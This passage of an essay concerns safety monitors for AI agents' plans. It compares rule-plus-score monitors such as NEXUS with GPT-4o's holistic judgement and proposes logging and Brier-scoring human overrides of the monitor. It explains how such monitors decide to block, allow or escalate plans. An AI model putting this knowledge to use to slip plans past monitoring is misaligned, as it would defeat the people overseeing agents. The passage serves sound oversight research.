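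Most of the evidence for this practice comes from other fields. With the biopsy ratings and the electroshock scale, for example, formulas made better use of experts' observations than the experts did. The closest test on agents is Overman and Bayati's. In the adventure games, five models each rated actions on a different ethical concern, such as honesty or fairness. A formula compared each action's ratings with those of the most cautious option and added up the differences, weighting every concern equally. This kept violations near the targets, but the study didn't compare the formula with a single model weighing all five concerns.

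NEXUS uses both fixed rules and a fitted score, which allows a partial comparison of the two. It always blocks a plan with two serious rule violations. If there is only one, it uses the score to choose between blocking the plan and asking the user. Adding the score to the rules raised the share of plans that got the right response (allow, block, ask or request a revision) from 36.7% to 64.1%. The score did not change which plans the system let through, because the rules alone determined that.

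GPT-4o, judging each plan as a whole, detected unsafe plans better than NEXUS (F1 of 0.956 against 0.881) on a harder test that the researchers wrote without using the rules' vocabulary. This counts against the idea that formulas beat holistic judgement on agents' plans. But the NEXUS formula was fitted to a few hundred synthetic plans, and its inputs left out facts that GPT-4o could draw from the text. When Hossain and colleagues refitted the NEXUS score on R-Judge, an outside collection of agents' runs, its F1 there rose from 0.848 to 0.892. A sensible next step would be to add GPT-4o's overall rating to the formula's inputs.

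### Letting reviewers overrule the formula, and keeping score

A reviewer who knows about a colleague's lost laptop should be able to overrule the formula. The company should record each override before the outcome is known, along with the formula's estimate, the reviewer's estimate and the fact that led the reviewer to disagree. It can then count the exceptions, as Meehl asked, and compare the reviewer's Brier score with the formula's on the same plans.

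Counting how often reviewers were right would be misleading, because a wrong approval does much more damage than a wrong block. Suppose each wrong block loses *c* = 1 and each wrong approval loses *h* = 500. If reviewers approve 300 plans that the formula would have blocked, and three of them do harm, the reviewers are right 99% of the time, but they save 297 and lose 1,500. If they block 300 plans that the formula would have approved, and three of them would have done harm, they are right only 1% of the time, but they save 1,500 and lose 297.

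To score the blocks, the company has to run a sample of the blocked plans in a sandbox and see what they would have done. To show that approvals against the formula go wrong less than 1 time in 500, it would need about 1,500 of them without any harm, more than most reviewers will make in years. Until it has that record, it is safer to allow such an approval only when the reviewer cites a fact that someone else can check, such as a backup the team has just restored successfully. If the same fact keeps appearing in the log, the company can add it to the formula.

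The case for scored overrides comes from studies of hiring and bail, where most people made worse decisions when they departed from a score and a minority made better ones. None of the agent studies here measured what happens when reviewers can overrule a calibrated monitor and later see how their exceptions turned out. The log of overrides would provide that evidence and give reviewers feedback they normally lack when judging plans.
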